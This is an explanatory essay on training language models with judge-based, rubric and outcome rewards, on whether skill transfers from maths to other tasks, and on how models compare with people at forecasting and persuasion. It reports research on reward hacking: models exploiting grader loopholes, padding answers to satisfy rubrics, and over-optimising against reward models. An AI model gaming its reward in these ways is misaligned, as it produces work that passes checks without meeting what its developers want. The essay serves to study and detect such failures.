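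Developers have tried to extend the reward to tasks that have no exact check, usually by having a language model score the answers. Several of these methods work, at least for a while. Whether they could produce a superhuman strategy depends on how the judge scores a good answer of a kind it has never seen.

### What is lost without an exact check

Without an exact check, a score may be noisy, late, costly or a matter of taste. Noise alone can do surprisingly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checks. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers were rewarded and right ones weren't. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Right answers still earned more than wrong ones over the whole set, so the model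 kept learning. Another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, so this tolerance varies.

Errors that follow a pattern are far more damaging, because a model can learn to produce the pattern. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, for some arithmetic problems the check wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

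When scores are slow and expensive to obtain, a model has fewer scored attempts to learn from. Wei gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test. Judges also disagree when quality is a matter of taste. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even experts agreed only moderately on creative writing, with a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

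### Is judging easier than producing?

The case for using a judge anyway is that people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced. Wei points out that a sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and that anyone can tell whether Instagram is working, although a team of engineers needed years to build it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this a very general principle and applies it to AI safety research.

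*The Future of Facts* (2026) gives two reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Recognising a name in a list is easier than remembering it, and for many problems, finding a solution takes far more computation than checking one. It isn't obvious that either reason applies to an essay or a business plan.

Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on short fiction. A small language model wrote several stories from the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, then compared the chosen story with a single story written without selection. The chosen story won more than half the time even when the small model had only two to choose from, and its advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. So the models could pick out stories better than their own average, though this is a modest standard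 because they had already written the winning story.

The principle fails in several situations:

- Checking may take as much work as producing. Wei's example is the sum of two 900-digit numbers.
- The judge may not know what to look for. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers would pay to avoid if they noticed them. Because buyers don't notice, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.
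- The judge may have to specify good answers in advance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that language models are much better at judging a given answer than at listing every acceptable one.
- The answers may come from a process that selects for passing the check. A judge that handles typical answers well can still fail on the unusual ones that such a process finds, and training by reward is a process of exactly this kind.

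### Choosing with a flawed judge

To estimate how much a flawed judge lowers the quality of the chosen answer, suppose a model writes 1,000 answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect judge would pick the best one, which has an expected quality of 3.2.

Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score, and the chosen answer has an expected quality of about 2.3. A perfect judge would get the same expected quality by picking the best of about 56 answers.

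This judge is wasteful but useful, because the answers it picks keep improving as it has more to choose from. Rare large errors can reverse this improvement. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality, in addition to the ordinary errors.

| Number of answers | Perfect judge | Ordinary errors | Ordinary errors and rare large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
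| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

The chance that at least one answer has the undeserved points is about 10% among 100 answers and 63% among 1,000. An answer that has them almost always scores highest, however bad it is, so choosing from ten times as many answers makes the expected result considerably worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if very large reward errors are common enough compared with very high quality, answers that pass an ever higher reward threshold end up no better on average than unselected ones. If the errors are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough, raising the threshold can improve average quality without limit. The two reward models they tested, which score answers according to human preferences, appeared to be of this safer type, but they warn that errors in practice are probably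 not independent of quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score at first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the method was to keep the best of n answers, the true gain followed the curve

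R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual output. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For the best of 1,000 answers d is about 2.4, and for the best of 60,000 it is about 3.2. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall.

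The third column of the table shows that ordinary independent errors can't explain the fall. The small reward models must have made larger errors, or errors linked to features of the answers that optimisation could select for. Larger reward models and more preference data improved the results.

But the benefit of extra data grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so if 1,000 comparisons supported a certain gain, twice that gain would take about a trillion. Optimising beyond the point that the data supports adds nothing and may do harm.

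### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward uses a list of weighted criteria written for each question, often by another model. A grader marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their combined weight divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about alcohol and 2 for not inventing side effects. An answer that includes the right dose and the warning but invents a side effect scores 0.8.

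Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. To check the grader, they had three stronger models apply the same rubrics. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply but the stronger models' scores soon levelled off. At the start of the medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria the grader had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically, the grader had accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

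A stronger grader made far fewer of these mistakes but revealed a flaw in the rubrics. When three judge models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Criteria that reward an answer for including something made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

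Graders can also look more reliable than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that its developers tuned until it agreed with people on 80% of a small sample, but it agreed with them on 51.9% of the full set. Rubrics seem to work best alongside exact checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two beat using either alone.

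A rubric can reward an unfamiliar way of meeting a listed criterion, but it gives no credit for a strength that nobody listed. This makes rubrics a poor tool for finding new kinds of quality.

### A model that grades its own work

In the training method that Motwani and colleagues developed, a model improves using only its own judgement and a short list of general criteria:

1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt.
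2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. An answer's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. After 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the list and gets half of the total weight. The older criteria share the other half.

Comparing answers keeps the reward informative when they are all fairly good and would get similar marks. The changing criteria address over-optimisation. A model trained on a single criterion kept getting better at it, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

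With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training raised the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric with ordinary marks.

These gains in open-ended work are real, but the model started from a low level, and after training it still lost most comparisons with untrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters from the same family. An unfamiliar story can win here even if nobody anticipated it, which is an advantage over a detailed rubric. But the judge is the model's original version and never improves, so the model can only learn to write what that version already preferred. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026)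 cites a similar conclusion from earlier research, that a model rewarding itself can sharpen what it knows but can't add information.

### A proof grader that is itself graded

A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no final answer to compare with an answer key, and a computer can't check it directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to grade such proofs, then used the grader to train a model that writes them.

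Mathematicians first marked a sample of proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor gaps) or 0 (seriously flawed). The grader received more reward the closer its mark was to theirs. But it could give a flawed proof the right mark while reporting flaws that weren't there. The team therefore trained another model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real. Adding this check to the grader's reward raised the average quality of its reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its marks less accurate.

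The proof writer also had to assess its own work. The proof's mark made up 76% of its reward and the accuracy of its self-assessment made up 24%:

| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correctly calls it complete | 1.00 |
| Seriously flawed | Accurately reports the flaws | 0.24 |
| Seriously flawed | Calls it complete | 0 |

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the grader needed new examples. The team ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

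The final model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grader. It could not solve the hardest Olympiad problems, though models have since proved much harder theorems.

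This method is the most open to unfamiliar answers of those that rely on a judge. The grader looks for faults and doesn't compare the proof with a known solution, so a valid proof that takes a strange approach can get full marks if the grader can follow it. The method depends on mathematicians agreeing about what counts as a fault, whereas two good editors may disagree about whether a digression is a fault or the best part of an essay.

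### The probability of a reference answer

Another method uses an example of a good answer instead of a judge. The model reasons about a question, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the example. Reasoning that points towards the example makes the example's words easier to predict, so it earns a higher reward.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several versions of this reward. Using the probability itself fails on long answers. Suppose the example has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the whole answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.6, the answer's probability is still only about 7 × 10⁻²³, and the reward is practically zero in both cases. The logarithm of the probability rises from −69 to −51, which is a large enough change for a model to learn from.

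On mathematics problems with short answers, the logarithmic reward worked about as well as an exact check. On long answers with no exact check, it only matched ordinary training to imitate the examples. The models also wrote much less reasoning, and their reasoning never grew longer again, so the method cut the reasoning in which a new strategy might have appeared.

Even if this reward worked better, it would be a poor way to surpass human practice, because reasoning that led to a better answer than the example could make the example less probable. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) instead gave answers that had passed a check a bonus for being easy to predict. The answers became more than three times as long and very repetitive, and their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

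### Rewards from real outcomes

The remaining option is to reward the model for the consequences of its actions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards of this kind, such as those based on whether a program runs, who wins a game or whether software ends up in the intended state. People still choose the goal and often build the environment, but nobody has to recognise a good strategy for it to be rewarded. These are the "grounded" rewards that David Silver and Richard Sutton recommend.

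The best results so far come from games, code and formal proofs, where the consequences of an attempt can be observed quickly and easily. In other domains, observing them can take far more time and effort. Suppose a company's usual sales pitch succeeds half the time and a new one succeeds 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would have to try each pitch on about 1,560 customers. A computer could run that many attempts at a programming task in an afternoon. Testing the pitches on customers might take months and would evaluate only one change.

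Long tasks also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit, since a single reward at the end of a two-year research project gives almost no information about its hundreds of decisions. Motwani and colleagues propose training on long tasks in stages, with criteria first for the sources, then the synthesis, then the final report. This would provide feedback sooner, but a judge would again have to decide what good early work looks like.

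### Would a judge reward a strategy it didn't understand?

A grader built on human preferences may mark down an answer because it is unfamiliar. Before 2016, such a grader would probably have given a low score to AlphaGo's early corner invasion.

The training method makes this worse. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven ordinary answers, which the grader scores at 0.7, and a better but unfamiliar one, which it scores at 0.4. GRPO gives each ordinary answer an advantage of +0.38 and the best answer −2.65, so training makes the best answer much rarer. The average reward rises, so the developers see no sign that anything went wrong.

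One reply is that people can often appreciate an idea they would never have thought of. Specialists quickly accepted the new method for primitive sets, for instance, but grandmasters did less well with AlphaZero's chess concepts, even after studying examples.

Another reply is that judges can have help. Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors when a task approaches or exceeds experts' ability. The model could also explain why a strange answer works, or show what happens 50 moves later. But a convincing explanation would also raise a bad answer's score, so the explanations need checking too.

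Some evidence suggests that judges become less reliable as answers approach the limit of their ability. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model graded answers without seeing a reference solution. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. As the model it was grading got stronger, the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17%. If this pattern held during training, the judge would be least reliable when the model was beginning to surpass it.

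Those answers were difficult, but not necessarily unfamiliar. Studies of research ideas test unfamiliarity more directly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) asked models to rate the novelty of ideas from 1 to 5, and they mostly gave 3s and 4s. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency, but also that a model's internal activity contained better information about novelty than its stated rating. Using that information improved the ratings by 22.3%. A stronger judge may not be enough, since *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found no significant gain from GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches.

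A judge can see that an idea is good without noticing that it is new, so these results don't prove that unfamiliar strategies would get low scores. Go would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could fit a grader to professional games from before 2016 and have it score the corner patterns that spread after 2017, using KataGo for the true value of each move. If the grader gave the new patterns low scores, the researchers could show it the continuations and see whether its scores improved. Success would be encouraging for open-ended tasks, though most of them have nothing like KataGo to check the grader's scores against.

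### Strategies that nobody intended

Reward hacking and a superhuman strategy can both begin with an unexpected method that earns a high score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that the creativity AlphaGo showed can appear as reward hacking when the reward only roughly matches what people want. Because training relies only on the score, it reinforces a loophole as strongly as a brilliant idea that scores the same.

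*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, random noise and bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that agree with the user. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the part of the score that comes from bias. To detect it, researchers can regrade the answers with a stronger judge from a different model family, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does every 20 training steps. A steadily growing gap between the two judges' scores suggests hacking, but a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. Regrading fails to detect hacking if both judges have the same bias.

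A model also has to find a loophole by chance before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a judge that accepted any answer written outside the required box, even if it was wrong. One model began to exploit the loophole at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another model, which had not been primed to write such answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole.

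The same condition applies to a new and better strategy, but loopholes are probably more common. Language models often write long, confident or flattering answers without special training, so a judge that favours such answers will reward them from the first step. An effective method that no expert has used will probably appear far less often, and the judge may not recognise it when it does. Training on open-ended tasks is therefore likely to reinforce the loophole first.

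## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

If training on mathematics also improved a model's judgement of a business plan, nobody would need to build a reward for business plans, and the flaws of judges and rubrics would matter much less. There is some reason to expect this, since splitting a problem into cases, checking a result and dropping a bad approach help in many kinds of work. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on mathematics also got better at planning how to move coloured boxes. But training could also teach habits that are useless or harmful elsewhere, and studies of transfer have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

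### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. Training method predicted transfer better than model size or family did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate written solutions often lost some.

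Those models differed in many other ways, so the team trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, using a check on the final answer. Two others imitated a larger model's correct solutions, one with its long reasoning and one without. The table gives average scores. The middle row is recalculated from the individual tests because two of the published averages don't match them.

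| Type of test | Original | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it changes the model less than imitation does. On mathematics problems, it mainly changed the model's use of words that steer an argument, such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also changed its use of many words irrelevant to the task.

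The gains in the bottom row are narrower than the average suggests. More than half of the improvement came from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The low starting score suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the expected form. The instruction-following score rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This ratio is 29% for tests that need little reasoning, but it would be about 5% without CoQA. The firmer finding is that imitation did a lot of damage, while reinforcement learning did almost none.

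*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less encouraging results when it compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 in others. A few models strongly affect the average for the other domains, since three lost more than 20 points and one gained 24.

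Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 across tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. Hu and colleagues think the gains didn't carry over because mathematics and code follow fixed logical steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements in a long document.

They also trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects. None of the versions improved significantly outside its own area. The mathematics version gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model given the same mathematics training gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. The knowledge version improved at mathematics but got worse at the knowledge tests, which cover very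 different subjects.

### Learning from games

Games also offer exact rewards that are easy to compute. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play both sides of noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a trading game, and rewarded them for winning. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

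The team found habits in the models' written reasoning that could plausibly help in both settings, including calculating expected value. A bet that wins two chips 40% of the time and loses one chip otherwise is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 chips on average, and a probability question in an exam may need the same calculation.

Later work suggests that self-play has a smaller effect. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models write 26 more games. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned to imitate a larger model's play, including its reasoning, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then added 2.4 points. Across the four models tested, it added between 0.3 and 2.8. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems had raised the average to 60.8%, so the larger model's reasoning probably explains most of the gain. When Qwen3-4B-Base imitated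 the moves without the reasoning, its average fell to 28.8%, well below where it had started. Among the benchmarks, tests of knowledge improved least.

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the code from *SPIRAL* and got 45% on a set of 40 competition problems, where the untrained model got 50%. The original study had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same set. The gap between 45% and 50% is only two problems, but the rerun clearly didn't reproduce the large gain. Their own method, which reached 60%, uses another language model to rate how abstract the reasoning in each game is, and gives more weight to games with reasoning that might be useful elsewhere. This brings back the risk that the model being trained can learn to exploit a judge's ratings.

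Training on single-player games can help too. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), training on 100 such games raised a small model's accuracy on new reasoning puzzles from 56.0% to 63.5%. Accuracy was 62.3% after training on mathematics and 59.0% after training on code. The changes on competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

### Why the studies disagree

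Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting models. Reinforcement learning on any subject may teach a base model to work through a question and give a clear answer, which improves scores almost everywhere. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so it had less of this to learn. *SPIRAL*'s results fit this explanation. Self-play added about 10 points to two Qwen base models but only 2 to a Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions.

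Transfer also depends on the training data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested 12 pairings of a training domain with a different test domain and found improvement in nine. Training on mathematics improved performance in every other domain, while training on database queries reduced performance in mathematics. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), training a base model on a set of programming problems lowered its score on a mathematics test by 13.8%. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual games and puzzles, suggests that such losses may occur because training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain but is wrong in another. In its experiments, training on broader mixtures of tasks transferred better.

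Researchers also disagree about what counts as a distant task. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and called ordinary mathematics tests "out-of-domain". Hu and colleagues treat code as outside the domain of a model trained on mathematics, although they found that training on either subject helps with the other.

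On similar tests, the two main studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both found little benefit for medicine. The model that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning gained only 2.6 points on a test of medical reasoning, compared with 15.1 on hard science questions and 10.9 on programming.

### Tests without an answer key

Medicine is very different from algebra, but a medical exam still has an answer key, as do most of the other tests described as distant, including those that need little reasoning. These tests can show whether skill carries over from one subject to another, but they provide little evidence about tasks where nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

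In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included tests of open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm, each on 5,000 prompts, and varied only the prompts and the reward. The reward came from either an exact check or a reward model trained on human preferences. In the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compared the trained models' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

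| Training | Mathematics | Code | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on mathematics improved AlpacaEval scores 45% as much as training on conversation did, and Arena-Hard scores 71% as much. That is substantial transfer to open-ended work, but much of it may again come from a base model learning to give a complete answer. Training on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, didn't help, and the resulting model scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Surprisingly, transfer was stronger in the other direction, with training on conversation improving mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

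The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores depend on an AI judge, which may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model. But when Yin and colleagues adjusted Arena-Hard for length and formatting, the model trained on conversation still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0% to 62.8%, so those two factors don't explain the difference.

Li, Pang and Yu (2026), in *RLVR Training of LLMs Does Not Improve Thinking Ability for General QA*, asked how much written reasoning contributes to such answers. They had one model write the reasoning and another write the answer from it, using a small model with 1.7 billion parameters and a large one with 8 billion.

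| Reasoning by | Answer by | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 67.0% | 46.0% |
| Large | Small | 82.5% | 56.6% |
| Small | Large | 66.0% | 61.2% |
| Large | Large | 83.5% | 67.7% |

In mathematics, the small model does almost as well as the large one if it can use the large one's reasoning. In general conversation, better reasoning helps, but the model that writes the answer matters more. The experiment doesn't quite establish the claim in the paper's title, because it compares models of different sizes, not one model before and after RLVR. But it suggests that even if training on mathematics improves a model's reasoning, general answers will benefit less than mathematical ones.

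Li and colleagues then trained the small model directly on general questions, with a reward model scoring the answers. Its average score rose from 0.184 to 0.218. When they combined the trained model's reasoning with the original model's answering, the score was only 0.185, compared with 0.215 for the reverse combination. The model had learned to write answers that scored better, but its reasoning had become hardly more useful.

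Their remedy is to train in two stages. The first stage trains the model only on its reasoning tokens, so better-scoring answers have to come mainly from more useful reasoning. The second trains reasoning and answer together. The resulting answers beat those from ordinary training 59% of the time. The model also considered what the user needed in 90% of its reasoning, up from 55%. This is a modest improvement in one small model, and the method still depends on a reward for open-ended answers, which transfer was supposed to make unnecessary.

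### Larger models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, which is much closer to the scale of the leading systems. They used 1,700 programming tasks made by their employer, Surge AI. The model improved on all six outside programming benchmarks. On a benchmark of 20 projects that take many hours, it completed five, up from one before training, although none of its training tasks were nearly as long.

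Mehta and colleagues compared runs by the original and trained models on tasks that only the trained model solved. The original had often missed a requirement, broken something that used to work, or tested only the cases its own code already handled. The trained model avoided these mistakes. They conclude that it had learned how to finish work, rather than anything new about programming. They also report that in an earlier experiment, training a model on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised its score on one of the same benchmarks from 20.5% to 26.3%.

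Such thoroughness could well help with open-ended work, such as a long research report. But good engineers already know these habits, so transferring them would make a model more reliable without giving it a strategy that people lack. To gain such a strategy through transfer, a model would have to discover an unfamiliar method in mathematics or code and then recognise where else it applies. None of these studies tested whether models can do this.

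Outsiders know even less about transfer in the leading closed models. Developers often combine exact checks with rewards based on human preferences, and they may add rubric rewards for particular kinds of work. If a new model gives better business advice than the last one, the cause could be its training in mathematics, but it could equally be a larger base model, newer text or thousands of graded business questions. Hu and colleagues trained their own models because they had trouble separating such causes even in open models with published training data.

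## Do models outperform people at forecasting, persuasion, diagnosis and negotiation?

Researchers can compare models with people on any task whose outcome they can eventually measure, however the models were trained. They can check whether a predicted event happened, whether a listener's opinion changed, or whether a biopsy confirmed a diagnosis. On such measures, models now roughly match the best forecasters, beat paid persuaders and far outscore individual general doctors on difficult cases. These scores don't show whether the models used a method that people lack.

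### Forecasting

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time guarantees 0.25. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

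q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) comes from luck, and (p − q)² comes from getting the odds wrong. For an event with a true chance of 80%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 and one who says 70% averages 0.17. Good forecasters therefore get similar scores, and ranking them takes many questions.

ForecastBench tests people and AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Its human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, where lower is better, against the superforecasters' 0.081. If the superforecasters had known the true odds exactly, that gap would mean the model was typically off by about 14 percentage points. Models' scores were improving by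 about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026.

AI systems reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On "dataset" questions, which ask how a series such as a share price will move, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Cassi's system also ranked above them on "market" questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

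Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where higher is better. Cassi's result made that objection out of date within three months. The company's *Not So Fast* raises a second objection, which still applies. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the benchmark estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

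Another difficulty is that forecasters receive the current market price on the market questions, so they could do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions scored worse than the price, and that none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. A Cassi system and the superforecaster median came closest. Parity on these questions therefore means that both did about as well as the price they were given.

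Live tournaments avoid an outdated human baseline because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. They also avoid the main risk of testing on past events, that a search engine will reveal the outcome. On questions that had already resolved, one system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that 1.65% of the system's search results may have leaked later information.

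Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest between its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 means level:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
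| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The result is consistent with either side being ahead by up to about six points, but not with the bots being as far behind as they were in 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

A bot did lead another contest, the Metaculus Cup, on 20 August, with people in second and third place. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. (He now works with a company that makes forecasting bots.)

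Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, discards what is old or irrelevant and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters described most of these methods long before language models could use them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites an estimate that this kind of supporting software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, so better models probably explain most of the improvement since 2025. Averaging more forecasts doesn't explain it, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

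The models could still be weighing evidence in an unfamiliar way. To find out, researchers could collect questions on which bots and professionals disagreed sharply, then have the professionals read the bots' reasoning without knowing the outcomes. If the bots were usually right, on enough questions to make luck unlikely, and the professionals couldn't see why, that would be evidence of a new strategy.

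It is also unclear how far models' forecasting skill extends. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes conditional forecasts, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election, as an open challenge. These forecasts are much closer to what a decision-maker needs, but they are hard to score. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won. Even if they win and the market crashes, the crash may have had another cause.

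### Persuasion

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, a 2025 paper by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid a bonus for persuading successfully. Some of the roughly 1,240 American participants answered a quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, which was either Claude or another participant. The persuader argued for either the right answer or a wrong one.

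| Persuader argued for | Chose that answer with Claude | Chose that answer with a paid person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| A wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

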